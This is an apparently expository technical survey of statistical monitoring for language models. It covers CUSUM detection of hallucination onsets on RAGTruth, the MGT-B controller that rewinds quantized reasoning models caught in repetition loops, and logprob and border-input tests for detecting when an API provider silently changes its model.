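|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy? | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes |
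| W | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The isolated high-entropy token at position 2 has no lasting effect. Two high-entropy tokens close together push the sum over the threshold at token 9, two tokens after the hallucination begins. A Shewhart chart, the older method that uses only the current observation, would have raised a false alarm at token 2.

### Lorden's bound

Gary Lorden asked in 1971 how short the delay could possibly be. He considered every detector with an average run length of at least γ and judged each by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable change point and the least favourable observations before it. As γ grows, no detector can do better than about

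delay ≈ ln γ / D, where D = KL(f₁‖f₀)

CUSUM's running sum explains this formula. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts Lorden's proof that a threshold of ln γ guarantees the required run length. After the onset, the sum rises by D per token on average, so it takes about ln γ / D tokens to reach the threshold.

In the toy example, D is 0.31 nats. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit on detection delay is ln(100)/0.31, or about 15 tokens. For real data, Itkin estimated D at 3.5 nats, which gives ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

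Each word in Itkin's data has 33 measured features, and D compares how those features are distributed on hallucinated words with how they are distributed on faithful ones. It is not a divergence between two next-token distributions. Many of the features describe the text itself, so we can't infer from the 1.3 tokens how fast a monitor of entropies or logprobs could be.

Even for these features, 1.3 tokens is only a rough guide. The bound holds in the limit where false alarms become very rare, and one per 100 tokens is not rare. The estimate of D assumes the features are independent and each follows a bell curve. A method without those assumptions put D at 2.8 nats, which gives a bound of 1.6 tokens. The formula also assumes successive observations are independent, but several of the features are running averages over earlier words. Tze Leung Lai extended the theory to dependent observations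 in 1998, but the estimate of 1.3 uses the simpler version. Dependent observations usually carry less new evidence per token, so the true limit is probably higher.

### What the 33 features measure

The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from supplied documents or data. Human annotators marked the passages that the source contradicts or doesn't support. Itkin converted the marks into a label for each word, so the "tokens" in the results below are words.

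Twenty of the features are text statistics, such as whether a word appears in the source and how many recent words are missing from it. Seven come from an entailment model that compares each sentence with the source. The other six come from TinyLlama, a small language model that assigns its own probabilities to the text. None of the features comes from the model that wrote the answer. TinyLlama's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.551 by itself, while the best single feature, a drop in the entailment score, reached 0.641. The detector therefore mostly checks content, and its results are useful here for what they show about delay.

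The detector also uses some information that would not yet be available during generation, so the measured delays may be too short. The entailment model scores a complete sentence and assigns that score to every word in it, including the first. Another feature is the word's position as a fraction of the answer's final length.

### How fast the detectors were

The test set had 2,700 generations, of which 943 contained a hallucination. Itkin set each detector's threshold to give one false alarm per 100 words of clean text, then measured the delay from the start of the first hallucination in each of the 943. The learned detector is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. Its output can trigger the alarm directly or feed a CUSUM.

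| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score for each word | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted trees, each word separately | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, direct threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

A CUSUM that modelled the features as independent and normally distributed took about 41 words to detect a hallucination, which was slower than the linear score. That model fits the features poorly, so its log ratios mostly added noise to the sum.

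The delays in the table exclude onsets that the detector missed. Itkin also calculated an average that counts each miss as a delay lasting the rest of the answer, which came to 56–66 words. This average is fairer to compare with Lorden's bound, because the bound covers all changes, including those a detector misses. It is more than 40 times the theoretical delay of 1.3 words.

Hallucinated passages are also short, with a median length of 5 words and a mean of 9.4 in RAGTruth. With a delay of 11 to 13 words, many alarms therefore come after the false passage has ended. The classical theory assumes the new distribution continues until the alarm, but an answer often returns to faithful text first, and the sum then starts to fall.

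### Where the speed came from

Most of the recurrent network's lead over the linear score came from scoring individual words better, rather than from its memory. Replacing the linear score with boosted trees, which still score one word at a time, cut the delay by 12.9 words. Adding a CUSUM to the trees cut it by another 4.5. Switching to the recurrent network then cut it by a further 1.9, which was within the noise. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, adding the CUSUM still cut the delay, by 3.4 words on average, and the gain from switching to the recurrent network remained indistinguishable from zero.

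Word order mattered more when the detector could read the finished text. A network that read in both directions classified individual words with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.802 for one that read only forwards and 0.817 for one that read only backwards. A live monitor cannot use later words because they have not been generated yet.

The remaining gap to the bound has a more technical explanation. CUSUM reaches the bound if it adds up the true log ratio ln(f₁/f₀), but a learned detector adds up a score that only approximates it. Let δ be the mean increase in the sum per word after the onset. With a threshold h, the delay is about h/δ. On faithful text, the run length grows roughly as exp(ωh), where ω depends on how often the score jumps upwards by chance. A run length of γ therefore needs h = ln γ / ω, and

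delay ≈ ln γ / (ωδ)

The product ωδ replaces D and can never exceed it. For the recurrent network, ω was 0.95 and δ was 0.82, so ωδ was 0.78 nats per word. The features contained 3.5 nats, 4.5 times as much, so using ωδ instead of D raises the predicted delay from 1.3 to 5.9 words.

Recalibrating the detector's confidence can't recover the loss. Doubling every score doubles δ and halves ω, so their product stays the same. Itkin also reshaped the scores to match the observed frequency of hallucination, which raised the product only to 0.87. Adding features from five fresh samples of each answer increased the divergence by 0.83 nats, but the retrained detector was no faster.

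One reason is that the features differ between faithful and hallucinated text mainly in spread and shape. The difference in means accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 nats, and the upward drift of a sum after the onset depends on that difference. A CUSUM designed to respond to changes in spread and correlation caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees, though only on text from the open-weight models.

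The formula still predicts a delay of 5.9 words, but the experiment measured 11.5. Neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, so each new word added less evidence than the formula assumes. Correcting the theory for this raises the prediction to about 126 words. Itkin considers this a large overestimate, because most detections came before the correlations had decayed. But the prediction may be less wrong than it looks, because 126 words is about the length of a whole answer and the 11.5 excludes the three-quarters of onsets that the detector missed.

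### The first hallucinated token

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined the probabilities of the models that wrote the answers, which Itkin's features don't include. They recomputed the logits of four open-weight models (Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) for the responses each model had written in RAGTruth. They then tested how well entropy separated the hallucinated tokens at each position in a false passage from ordinary tokens.

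The AUROC was close to 0.8 at the first hallucinated token for all four models, but only slightly above 0.5 at later positions. We would expect this if models are uncertain when they begin a hallucination but confident as they continue it. Itkin found that even TinyLlama, which was reading text it had not generated, was less certain at the onset, where its average entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66.

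A CUSUM built on entropy alone is poorly suited to this pattern. Its advantage comes from adding up weak evidence over many tokens, but here most of the evidence arrives at one token. After that, the sum is as likely to shrink as to grow. A Shewhart chart may work better. Xie and colleagues explain that, for a given false-alarm rate, it has the highest chance of detecting a change at the moment it happens.

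But an AUROC of 0.8 is a weak basis for an immediate alarm. If the scores of ordinary and first hallucinated tokens follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary tokens catches only about 13% of onsets. RAGTruth has roughly 5 onsets per 1,000 words, so in 10,000 words the monitor would catch about six of the 50 onsets and raise about 100 false alarms. Snel and Oh also found that the first hallucinated token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others, so the monitor could do much better or much worse on any particular answer.

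Hidden states might provide evidence at later tokens that entropy does not, but the results conflict. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), simple linear classifiers on a model's hidden states far outperformed uncertainty scores at flagging invented names and other entities in long answers. Itkin trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B to flag any unsupported word in RAGTruth, but they reached AUROCs of only 0.54 and 0.57. Invented entities may be easier to detect than unsupported words in general.

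### False alarms per token and per document

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds strict, but it applies to every token. If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting through a faithful document of 120 tokens without one would be 0.99¹²⁰, or 30%. The monitor would interrupt the other 70%. Applied to the RAGTruth test set, that is about 1,230 of the 1,757 clean generations, while the recurrent network with CUSUM caught about 226 onsets. (Real false alarms tend to cluster, so they would probably affect fewer documents, with more alarms in each.)

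The monitor would need an average run length γ of about 2,340 tokens to raise false alarms in only 5% of such documents. Lorden's bound on the delay rises only from 1.3 to 2.2 tokens, because it depends on the logarithm of γ. At the rate the learned score achieved, the predicted delay rises from 5.9 to about 10 tokens. Itkin tested run lengths only up to 200 tokens, so it is unknown how many onsets a usable monitor would catch.

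The high false-alarm rate also makes the share of onsets caught harder to interpret. Itkin counted an onset as caught if the first alarm came anywhere between the onset and the end of the answer, and as missed if an alarm had already gone off. Some detections could therefore be luck. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) compares each monitor with random alarms at the same false-alarm rate to account for this. Itkin's results don't include such a comparison.

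An alarm that goes off at random, with a probability of 1% per word, gives a rough baseline. In an answer of 126 words, the average in the test set, with the onset halfway through, it would catch the onset 25% of the time, with a mean delay of 28 words. The linear score was hardly better, catching 31% with a mean delay of 30.8 words. The recurrent network with CUSUM caught 24%, about the same as chance, but its mean delay was much shorter, at 11.5 words. Of the detectors in the table, only the boosted trees, at 40%, clearly caught more onsets than random alarms would. The recurrent network's advantage seems to be its speed rather than the number of hallucinations it finds, though the exact comparison depends on where the onsets fall.

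An operator can avoid confusing tokens with documents by setting the threshold on complete answers. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold so that no more than a target share of good answers ever triggers an alarm. With 99 good answers for calibration and a target of 5%, their simpler method allows four of them to trigger an alarm. It counts one extra false alarm as a margin, which gives (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. The guarantee holds on average, provided future answers resemble the calibration set.

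In a test on Mistral 7B's step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the monitor used the lowest token logprob in each step as the warning signal. With a target of 30% false alarms, it caught about half of the wrong solutions. A separate model that read each step and judged whether it was correct caught more than 90%. Scores that used the whole next-token distribution, such as self-certainty, did no better than the logprob of the chosen tokens.

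A change detector can also run on whole answers instead of tokens. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes scoring each completed interaction and running a sequential alarm on the scores, to detect whether hallucinations become more common after a model update or a change in what users ask. Such a monitor can't interrupt a false sentence, but it can wait for evidence from many answers before raising an alarm.

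De Negri and colleagues studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, and found that a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise its alarm late. They set every monitor's threshold to flag about 5% of healthy responses. On the open model Apertus 8B, a rule that only checked whether the response had hit the limit had an AUROC of 0.999, but its median alarm came 3,276 tokens after the loop began. A monitor that looked for unusually low average entropy over recent tokens had an AUROC of 0.997, and its median alarm came 536 tokens after the loop began. A linear classifier on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.999, and its median alarm came 172 tokens before the loop began.

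## Rewinding a reasoning model when its probabilities suggest a loop

Reasoning models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on competition mathematics. A distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature, and looping became less common as the temperature rose.

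*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) introduces MGT-B, a controller for small quantized models, which store their weights at reduced precision to save memory. When MGT-B raises an alarm, it deletes the recent text, returns the model to an earlier saved state and restarts generation with different settings.

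### Why a confident loop looks healthy

A tempting way to monitor generation is to compare each token's logprob with the value that the entropy predicts. If the model draws token W from its own distribution p, the expected logprob is

E[ln p(W)] = Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v) = −H(p)

so D = ln p(W) + H(p) averages zero. The toy distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.802. D is 0.445 if the model draws the first token, −0.808 for the second and −1.501 for the third, and weighting these by their probabilities gives zero.

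The proof does not depend on what the text says, so a running total of D has no tendency to drift when the model goes wrong. In a confident loop, the total barely changes. Suppose the next token in the loop has a probability of 0.999 and one other token has the remaining 0.001. The logprob is −0.0010 and the entropy is 0.0079, so D is 0.0069. A hundred such tokens add 0.69 to the total, which is less than the change from a single draw of the second token in the toy distribution.

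Common sampling settings can make D exactly zero. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the loop's next token reaches 0.9 by itself, it is the only token left to sample. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, fed repeated passages to eleven open models and calculated when this would happen. By the last ten repetitions, top-p sampling at 0.9 would have made it impossible to leave the loop in 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model.

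The identity holds only if the monitor uses the same distribution as the sampler. If the model samples the toy distribution at temperature 0.5 but the monitor reads logprobs at temperature 1, D averages 0.32 instead of zero, and the total drifts upwards even when the text is good.

Ettifouri and colleagues tested a running total of D in an earlier paper, *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026). They made 100 artificial token streams of each type and set an alarm to trigger whenever the total left a fixed statistical band. The alarm flagged 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. They designed the streams to illustrate the problem, so these percentages don't estimate performance on real text.

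*Circular Reasoning*, by Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), found that entropy drops towards zero when repetition begins. But low entropy is also normal in good reasoning. In *REWIND*, by Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had a mean token entropy of 0.177 nats, compared with 0.371 for incorrect ones. A monitor would therefore miss low-entropy loops if it flagged only high entropy, and would interrupt many correct solutions if it flagged only low entropy.

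### How MGT-B detects trouble and rewinds

MGT-B therefore combines the probabilities with a direct check for repeated text. It scores 64-token windows, starting a new one every 32 tokens. The score is a weighted sum of six features, and the last column shows how each would probably change in a confident loop.

| Feature | Weight | In a confident loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | 0.15 | Falls |
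| Mean negative logprob of the chosen tokens | 0.10 | Falls |
| Repeated phrases of 6 to 8 tokens | 0.20 | Rises |
| Growing confidence in repeated phrases | 0.35 | Rises |
| Local rise in entropy | 0.18 | Stays low |
| Local fall in entropy | 0.02 | Rises at the start |

A confident loop lowers the first two features and so makes the text look healthier. The drop in entropy that Duan and colleagues observed at the start of a loop has almost no weight. MGT-B therefore relies mainly on the two repetition features to recognize loops, while most of the others respond to uncertainty. (The weights are only a rough guide, because a feature's influence also depends on how much it varies.)

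The next step is calibration by position, since a score that is unusual near the start of a solution may be ordinary later on. MGT-B compares each window with reference scores from the same part of other solutions. If 4 of 99 reference scores are at least as high, the tail probability q is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05. It then computes

e = average of γq^(γ−1) over γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

and adds ln e to a running sum that, like CUSUM, restarts from zero if it has gone negative. A window with q = 0.5 subtracts 0.58, one with q = 0.05 adds 0.68, and one with q = 0.01 adds 1.69. In the main experiment the alarm threshold was 11.43. Starting from zero, the sum would reach it after seven consecutive windows at q = 0.01, which cover 256 tokens.

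When an alarm goes off, MGT-B goes back to 64 tokens before the sum last restarted and deletes everything after that point. It also restores the earlier state of the monitor's records and of the key-value cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens. Otherwise, the deleted text would still influence what came next through the cache.

The model then resumes at a temperature of 0.6, with a penalty on tokens it has already used and a ban on suspect phrases. MGT-B allows at most three retries. If the monitor raises no alarm, the output is identical to what the model would have written without it.

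### Why the threshold has no proved false-alarm rate

*E-detectors* (2022) gives conditions under which a sum of this kind has a guaranteed average run length between false alarms. For MGT-B, these conditions require the factor e to average at most 1 on healthy text, whatever the earlier windows contained. This would be true if q were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of those windows, because γq^(γ−1) integrates to 1 over that range. But neighbouring windows share half their tokens, so a high score makes another more likely, and the next factor can then average well above 1.

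A rough calculation suggests the condition fails in practice. If it held, a threshold of 11.43 would guarantee an average of at least about 92,000 windows (exp(11.43)) before a false alarm. In the development data for that threshold, 3 of 62 healthy solutions triggered a false alarm. At the average solution length, those 62 would contain only about 8,400 windows.

The measured rate of 4.84% (3 in 62) comes from a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. Ettifouri and colleagues set the nominal rate of their earlier controller at 5% but measured about 20%.

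### Results on MATH-500

Ettifouri and colleagues tested MGT-B on a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model attempted each of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark three times, with up to 20,000 tokens per attempt. As a control, the researchers applied the same repairs at random points.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts with an intervention | Tokens sampled per attempt | Attempts that hit the limit |
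|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 54.73% | 0% | 4,367 | 2 |
| MGT-B | 56.40% | 22.6% | 4,591 | 18 |
| Random interventions | 54.60% | 9.4% | 4,361 | 4 |

MGT-B sampled 5.14% more tokens, including those it later deleted, and produced 25 more correct answers in 1,500 attempts, a gain of 1.67 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 2.80). Of the 339 attempts that MGT-B interrupted, 53 changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong.

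Ettifouri and colleagues based the random control's frequency on how often MGT-B intervened in development data, but in the test the control intervened less than half as often as MGT-B. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the benefit of well-timed alarms from the benefit of intervening more often.

The gain also probably did not come from breaking endless loops. Such a loop runs to the length limit, and only 2 of the 1,500 unmonitored attempts did so, so breaking endless loops can account for at most 2 of the 53 corrections. The others must have come from interrupting shorter repetitions or uncertain passages, or from chance on a second try.

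The accuracy without monitoring is also surprisingly low. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.60% on MATH-500 for the same model with a different 4-bit method, about 28 points higher. The prompt, scorer and length limit also differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from quantization. A gain of 1.67 points might disappear with a better setup.

Using more computation improved accuracy far more. Ettifouri and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem on one seed (one full run through the benchmark) and took the most common answer. This reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 56.2% for MGT-B on that seed, but used about 4.84 times as many tokens. They did not test voting with two or three samples, which would have shown how much accuracy improves with a smaller increase in computation.

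### How much the probabilities add

The researchers also tested versions of MGT-B with parts removed or changed, using the same seed. Each problem accounts for 0.2 percentage points, so most of the differences are too small to interpret individually.

| Version | Accuracy | Problems with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 55.2% | 0 |
| Full MGT-B | 56.2% | 107 |
| Monitor of repeated text only | 56.0% | 35 |
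| Always rewind 1,024 tokens | 56.8% | 107 |
| Rewind without changing the settings | 54.0% | 107 |
| Rewind and lower the temperature | 54.8% | 107 |
| Rewind and penalize used tokens | 52.2% | 107 |
| Rewind and block suspect phrases | 55.4% | 107 |

The model solved one more problem with the full monitor than with the repetition monitor, but the full monitor raised alarms on three times as many problems. With the repetition monitor, the model also sampled slightly fewer tokens than it did with no monitor. The experiment doesn't show that the probabilities improved the final answers. However, it used only one seed, which can't establish that the two monitors are equally good, and it didn't test a monitor that used only probabilities.

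The repetition-loop tests by De Negri and colleagues support the same conclusion. The table gives each monitor's median delay, in tokens, from the start of a loop to the first alarm.

| Monitor | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recent tokens that repeat earlier text | 148 | 231 | 192 |
| Low average negative logprob | 400 | 945 | 347 |
| Low average entropy | 536 | 964 | 496 |

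The repetition monitor was faster on all three models. On Llama, the entropy monitor also missed 16% of the loops, and its median excludes those misses. De Negri and colleagues explain that confidence rises only once the model starts repeating the previous cycle, so the probabilities give no advance warning. They did not test MGT-B's most heavily weighted feature, which tracks how confidence grows within repeated phrases.

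The repairs matter at least as much as the monitor. Penalizing used tokens on its own was clearly harmful, scoring 4 points below the full system. Chen and Wang found that DRY, a penalty on repeated phrases, lowered scores by 2.5 to 14.2 points on two mathematics benchmarks, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Lowering the temperature is also a strange way to escape a loop, since Pipis and colleagues found more looping at low temperatures. MGT-B nevertheless combines both changes with phrase blocking, and the combination scored higher than any of the three alone.

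Probabilities may be more useful for choosing where to rewind. REWIND finds the token with the highest entropy, moves back to the sharpest nearby rise in entropy and regenerates from there. Ding and colleagues added this step to a method that regenerates from random points, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.6% to 77.6% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, their system regenerates up to eleven times in each of 16 blocks, so it needs much more compute than MGT-B. In MGT-B, choosing the rewind point from the running sum did no better than always going back 1,024 tokens.

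### No gain on harder problems

On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, the same model scored 16.67% without the monitor and 16.60% with it, and it sampled 2.10% more tokens with the monitor. Only five of the 1,500 verdicts changed, two for the better and three for the worse. A second automatic judge accepted about twice as many answers, but the difference was the same, at 0.07 percentage points.

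Ettifouri and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the ability to solve these problems, in which case rewinding can't help much. Calibration could also explain the result. They raised the threshold from 11.43 to 47.69 for Omni-MATH, and MGT-B then intervened in only 4.6% of attempts. At the higher threshold, 14 of 299 development solutions had triggered an alarm. Because the development set had only 300 problems and the model fails most problems of this kind, those 299 solutions were probably mostly wrong. A threshold that raises alarms on fewer than 5% of mostly wrong solutions will miss most failures.

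Another option is to withhold doubtful answers instead of repairing them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) averaged the largest 10% of negative logprobs in each final answer and its explanation, and rejected answers with high averages. With a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B model and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, this cut wrong submissions on Omni-MATH from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%. Token probabilities can therefore be useful on problems where MGT-B's rewinding was not.

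### Warning before the repetition starts

Duan and colleagues try to predict loops from hidden states instead of next-token probabilities. They average the model's last-layer hidden states over each sentence, and a linear classifier scores how much the average resembles a loop. A CUSUM adds up the scores and raises an alarm if the sum stays high for several sentences. The method targets loops of repeated statements, which often follow several failed attempts at self-correction, and does not cover loops of repeated digits.

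Across eight reasoning models, the method flagged 64% to 76% of these loops early, on average about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses. For a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged 76% of loops and 28% of normal responses. About 6% of that model's responses on a general science benchmark contained such loops, so at the same rates only about one in seven alarms would be correct.

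Ettifouri and colleagues had no labels marking where loops began, so they could not measure MGT-B's detection rate or delay. Duan and colleagues measured both but did not test whether acting on the warning leads to more correct answers.

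## Detecting that the model behind an API has changed

The monitors described so far check single responses for anomalies. But a provider can change the model behind an API while every response still looks normal, for example by quantizing the weights to save money, fine-tuning the model, editing the system prompt or updating the server software. Customers may not find out for weeks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected that long, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

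### Testing whether two distributions are equal

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. Let P be the distribution of responses from a reference model, and Q the distribution from the API for the same prompts and sampling settings. The auditor uses samples from both to test the null hypothesis that P = Q. The reference samples can come from the published weights if the model is open-weight, or from the API's own earlier responses if it is closed.

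Detecting a changed model is easier than judging whether one answer is true, because the auditor can choose the prompt, repeat it as often as necessary and measure how much the responses vary when nothing has changed. Nobody has to label the answers right or wrong. Suppose a model picks "heads" in 50% of simulated coin tosses before an update and 60% afterwards. The auditor can't detect the difference from one response, but with 1,000 responses from each version, a gap of 10 percentage points is about 4.5 times its standard error.

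Gao and colleagues compared whole responses using MMD, which Oblovatny and colleagues applied to hidden states. To compare two responses, Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions at which both have the same token. They simulated two kinds of change, quantization and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical mark that lets a provider recognize its own output). With 25 prompts, an average of ten responses per prompt and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%.

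The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts came from Wikipedia. Training on one kind of text usually affects a model's output on other kinds, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what the provider changed.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the expense of hourly audits would add up.

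### Tracking the logprobs of one token

Chauvin and colleagues, who surveyed logprob access on OpenRouter, reduced the cost of detecting changes with a method called logprob tracking. They send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the logprobs returned with it. Each request yields several numbers instead of one randomly drawn token.

Because those numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, logprob tracking treats each one as a sample from a distribution and compares averages:

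1. Collect N responses from before the suspected change and N from after it.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest logprob on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob within each group, giving āᵢ before and b̄ᵢ after.
4. Compute the mean absolute gap over the n tokens seen, S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

For example, suppose one token has logprobs of −0.48, −0.50 and −0.52 in three requests before an update, and −0.58, −0.60 and −0.62 in three requests after it. Suppose another token has logprobs of −1.55, −1.60 and −1.65 before the update, and −1.40, −1.45 and −1.50 after it. The averages have moved by 0.10 and 0.15, so S = 0.125.

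A permutation test checks whether this gap could be noise. It shuffles the six responses into two new groups of three, recomputes S, and repeats. If the model hasn't changed, the original S should be typical of the values from these random splits. Here, only the original split and its mirror image, out of 20 possible splits, give an S as large as 0.125, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. This is the lowest p-value possible with three responses per group. With ten per group, there are 184,756 splits and the minimum is about 0.00001.

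To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small model modifications. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise to the weights. They also mixed their requests with simulated traffic from other users to reproduce the fluctuations of a real server. The AUROC here is the chance that comparing the original with a variant gives a higher score than comparing the original with itself.

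| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra benchmark overlap, so the advantage in accuracy is uncertain. Their costs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. These costs assume one round of requests per hour, but each test used ten rounds from before the change and ten from after. At that rate, an auditor would need about ten hours after a change to collect as much data as each test used.

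Logprob tracking could detect one step of fine-tuning on one conversation. It also reached an AUROC of 0.9 when only about 0.1% of a model's weights had been deleted. Model equality testing didn't reach that AUROC until half the weights had been deleted.

All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. But Chauvin and colleagues used the same very low learning rate for both, and developers usually train LoRA at a much higher one, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

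### Suspected changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At that scale, a 5% false-positive rate would have been useless because it would have produced about 227 false alarms a day.

The live monitor was far less sensitive than the laboratory test because it used a much stricter rule. It compared each 24-hour window with the next, and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the logprobs moved by an average of one nat, which changes a probability by a factor of about 2.7. The monitor would probably have missed most of the small changes in TinyChange.

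The monitor still flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were on open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the monitor missed.

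### Why nearly tied tokens reveal small changes

Without logprobs, an auditor sees only the sampled tokens. A single token usually carries little information, but the auditor can choose prompts for which it carries much more.

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by Δ. At temperature T, softmax gives the first token the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

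If the provider modifies the model, Δ changes slightly. The resulting change in p depends on the derivative:

dp/dΔ = p(1 − p) / T

This is largest at Δ = 0, where the tokens are tied, p = ½, and its value is 1/(4T). Lowering the temperature therefore makes the response to a change steeper there.

The auditor can't observe p directly and has to estimate it from n sampled tokens, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the squared derivative by the variance of a single draw gives the Fisher information about Δ in one token:

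I(Δ) = (dp/dΔ)² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p) / T²

This is the Fisher metric for a small step in Δ. It determines statistical power because, with n tokens, a small shift ε in Δ is ε√(nI) standard errors from no change.

| Temperature | p after the gap moves from 0 to 0.01 | Fisher information at a gap of 0 | Fisher information at a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 25 | 20 |
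| 0.01 | 0.731 | 2,500 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 250,000 | Practically 0 |

If two candidate tokens start with equal logits, an auditor needs about 160,000 samples at temperature 1 to measure a 0.01 shift in their logit difference as two standard errors from zero, but only 16 at temperature 0.01. If the logits start 0.1 apart, lowering the temperature eventually makes the shift harder to detect, because the model chooses the same token almost every time both before and after the change.

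Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for any number of tokens. If the weights move a small distance in direction h, the squared signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR² = (1/T²) hᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jh

where J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The matrix in the middle is the one at the centre of the pullback metric G, but here the step is in the weights instead of the hidden state. As T approaches zero, SNR² goes to zero if one token has the highest logit, and to infinity if two or more are tied for highest, for almost every direction h. The researchers call prompts that produce such a tie border inputs.

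Exact ties are common in practice, though they should almost never occur among real numbers. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to the same computational noise that makes logprobs fluctuate. At a temperature of exactly zero, the sampler takes the highest logit, so repeated requests can give different tokens only if noise changes which logit is highest. The formula for p doesn't describe this case exactly, but the logic is similar. If the noise is small, a slight change in the average gap is enough for the sampler to pick the same token every time. The nondeterminism that logprob tracking has to average out therefore makes border inputs visible at temperature zero.

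### Monitoring with border inputs

In the resulting method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the auditor first sends many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. If a border input has two equally likely answers, three attempts will produce both 75% of the time. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times to record its usual distribution of answers, and later draws a few new samples to compare with it.

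With only three new samples per prompt, the auditor would get frequent false alarms from a rule that, in theory, could detect a change whenever a token appears in one set of samples but not the other. If an unchanged model is equally likely to return either of two tokens for a prompt, it returns the same one all three times a quarter of the time. Across five such prompts, this happens at least once 76% of the time.

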